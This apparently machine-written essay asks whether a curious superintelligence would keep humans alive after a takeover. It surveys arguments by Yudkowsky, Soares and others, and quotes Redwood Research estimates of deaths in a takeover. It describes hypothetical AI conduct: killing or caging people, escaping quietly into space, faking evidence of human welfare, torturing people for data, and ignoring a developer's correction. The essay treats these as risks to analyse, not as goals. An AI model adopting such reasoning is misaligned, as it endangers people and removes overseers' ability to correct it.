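An AI might value humanity as part of its own history. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could then preserve our brains in amber, or keep a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. They mostly expect a superintelligence to just kill people, but they can't rule out that it would keep such records, or occasionally run a digital copy of someone under controlled conditions.

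Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider the most plausible way they know of for humanity to go on living after such an AI has taken over to be a happy ending. The AI's space probes meet distant aliens, who buy a copy of one of these files and run the people in it for their own purposes.

A machine that studies people only to predict aliens, such as the gold-maker, would get diminishing returns from more data. If it uses simulated histories to estimate how often civilizations become warlike, running a hundred times as many makes the estimate only ten times as precise. Humanity's real future would add just one more history.

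*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an online essay, takes the opposite view. It argues that a simulation teaches an agent nothing new, because it only works out the implications of what the agent already knows. New patterns have to come from outside, and human civilization is their richest known source. Like Turchin, the essay concludes that the agent should keep everything available, because it can't know which patterns will help it against a rival from another star. The essay expects the agent to escape quietly into space and leave something behind to watch us.

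Its own example of a sterile simulation is a chess program that plays against itself. But self-play has made chess programs much stronger than any human, so an agent can learn a great deal by working out the implications of known rules. If a program has the rules wrong, however, self-play will not reveal the mistake, which is why a model of people also needs checking.

The essay also compares humanity to Potosí, the silver mountain in what is now Bolivia. Spain worked its mines with forced labor, and most of the richest ore ran out. A commenter raises much the same problem, asking whether an AI would learn more from people toiling in "the creativity salt mines."

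### Low cost and irreversible loss

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the tiny sacrifice needed to spare humanity, which defenders often cite, is not enough to make a superintelligence do it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the Earth, and would lose 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by doing so. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault wouldn't necessarily send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford to.

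Yudkowsky thinks trade wouldn't solve the problem. To sell Arnault a cookie for $77, you need him to value it that much and to be unable to get one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky aims this argument at people who expect an indifferent AI to spare the Earth because space is large. A curious AI has at least some wish to keep what it can learn from, so it isn't indifferent, and that wish is much easier to satisfy if doing so takes few resources. Yudkowsky accepts this. By his figures, 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, would be enough to keep every human body running, "if Something wanted to do that." The cookie example is harder for defenders to answer because it raises the best-use objection again. Their argument works only if the AI can't get the same information elsewhere with fewer resources.

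Another reply is that extinction is irreversible and the AI can't yet know what questions it will want to ask. In *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI, Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) add that the AI may be wrong about its own goals, and ask it not to kill anyone until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

One reader answered the letter in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. The AI said it would probably keep people "in some form" at first, because that would take few resources. But its top priority would be working out the best strategy, and it would eventually succeed, so its initial uncertainty would not protect people for long.

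How long the AI would preserve the system depends on what the AI is uncertain about. It might work out which machines make squiggles fastest by thinking harder, but to learn whether there are aliens in a distant galaxy, it would have to wait for evidence, perhaps for billions of years. Uncertainty of this kind could protect the system for a very long time, though perhaps only as a file.

An AI also can't rerun history. It can simulate the Roman Empire many times, but only evidence from the real one can show which simulation came closest. An AI that wants to understand the past therefore has a strong reason to preserve archives, ruins and DNA, and to ask living people what they remember. Once it has recorded their answers, this interest in history gives it a reason to preserve those people only if it also wants to know what they will do next.

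### Changing one condition at a time

An AI might control the Earth alone and have nothing to fear from people, but still have questions about them that its records and models can't answer. If the answers are worth more to it than the resources people use, the keep-or-use rule implies that it should keep a living population, though not necessarily a free one.

If the AI learns more, the motive may strengthen at first. Scientists needed better instruments to discover that lunar beads held water, and an AI that found traces of another civilization would have new questions about ours. But unless people keep producing new kinds of behavior, the AI will run out of questions worth asking. It would then have reason to keep only its records, in case it had missed something.

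Better simulation weakens the motive more directly, because the AI can study the simulation instead of people. It would still need people to check the simulation's results, but a sample would usually be enough. Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* expects that once the AI had calibrated its simulations, it would not need humans at all, in which case only the information about them would survive.

More resources strengthen the motive, as the example of the planets shows, and would let an AI keep a whole population alive. It might even leave people free if it wanted to see what they did undisturbed. But a more advanced AI could also do more with each ton of matter, so the Earth's matter would become more valuable to it even as the planet became a smaller share of its total resources. It would still prefer uploads to living bodies if it could learn as much from uploads.

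Time pressure weakens this motive most early on, when an AI has the most left to learn, and so the most to gain from waiting, but may also be fighting for control. Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, even if the industrial expansion that followed did not wipe out humanity. It also thinks a very weak wish to keep people alive would do little to prevent those deaths. Killing fewer people might sometimes help the AI, for instance by letting it keep human allies for a while.

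In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a sharper divide, with "either relatively few deaths or outright extinction," because people would fight back. An AI that won such a war in a hurry might be left with only the records that survived. Curiosity alone would then support only the survival of some information.

A race for territory between rival AIs weakens the motive, perhaps until only files are left, but rivals that want something from people may treat them better. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish AI that can either trade with humans or steal from them. If humans can move to a competitor, the AI has a reason not to take too much. If they can't, they do worse, although the AI may still leave them part of what they make.

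AIs that got information from people's inventions or conversations might likewise compete to offer them good conditions, in which case a fairly free population could survive. But this protects people only if they can leave, and an AI that wanted to keep its subjects to itself might not let them.

The AI might also worry about rivals it hasn't met. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that keeping its creators alive could show aliens that an AI is trustworthy. This motive concerns reputation and has little to do with curiosity. It favors a population that visibly does well, but according to the essay, an AI might find it easier to fake the evidence. A friend of the essay's author asked, "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?"

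The danger people pose to an AI weakens the case for a free population much more than the case for a sample, which is easier to guard. A frightened AI might even ruin the Earth so that nobody who escaped could live there. If the AI became powerful enough, it could be less strict and let people live in large numbers under constant watch. Several superintelligent guards for each person might use little energy compared with the person's own body.

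It also matters why the AI wants to learn. An AI with terminal curiosity, which values learning for its own sake, would always have a reason to keep learning, but it can easily switch to studying something else. Alexander wonders whether lizard people would seem more interesting after a thousand years of studying humans. Terminal curiosity gives the AI a reason to keep a human population alive only as long as people remain among the most rewarding things to study.

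An AI with instrumental curiosity would study something to answer particular questions that serve its goals. If, to survive, it had to understand how biological minds build machines, it would keep studying humans even if it found them dull, and studying lizard people instead might not help. But once it had its answer, it would have no reason to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do this kind of learning without anything like human fascination, just as chess programs win without a drive to win. Records and a sample of humans would probably be enough to answer most such questions.

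Several of these conditions would change together. By the time an AI had enough resources to spare the Earth easily, it would probably also have become much better at simulating people. The motive might therefore be weak early on, when the AI still had much to learn but was hurried and afraid. It might also be weak later, because even a safe AI with ample resources would have little left to learn from people. People's best chance would be in between, and that period would have to last until the AI had another reason to keep them.

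### Interest without concern

Survival might not be good for the survivors. A reader of the letter by Miller and colleagues worried that its arguments could replace a risk of extinction with a risk of lives not worth living. None of the arguments clearly gives an AI a reason to make anyone's life go well.

*Godseed* (2014) considers an AI whose goal is to gather as much true information as possible, and calls that goal "rather ruthless." To learn how much pain humans can bear, such an AI might torture them in various ways and measure their responses. Alexander imagines it keeping people in tanks, or letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered, to compare the two.

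A wish to preserve humanity could also lead the AI to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that people who want to protect nature don't want to protect all of it equally. They campaign for pandas and ignore giant earwigs. If they could, many would alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI might find some human states of mind just as objectionable and breed people without loneliness or music.

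*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* responds to some of these worries by arguing that an AI that interferes with people spoils its own data, much as a developer can spoil a language model by training it on text that another model wrote. The AI can learn more about what people do by themselves if it interferes less.

The point is sound, but it protects people only if the AI's questions are about undisturbed life. Even then, the AI might not help them, because curing a plague would also change the result.

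Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI would treat us well only if it had a motive separate from its interest in studying us. Factory farms gave chickens miserable lives because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Conditions improve when people who care about the chickens, and not just the eggs, put pressure on the farms. An AI that cared about us even a little could both study us and treat us well, but its interest in studying us would not make it care.

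If relying on curiosity turned out to be a mistake, the developer might have no way to correct it. Alexander points out that someone with an obedient AI could order it to be curious, and then order it to stop if it began to cut people open. An AI built to be curious above all else would have no reason to obey.
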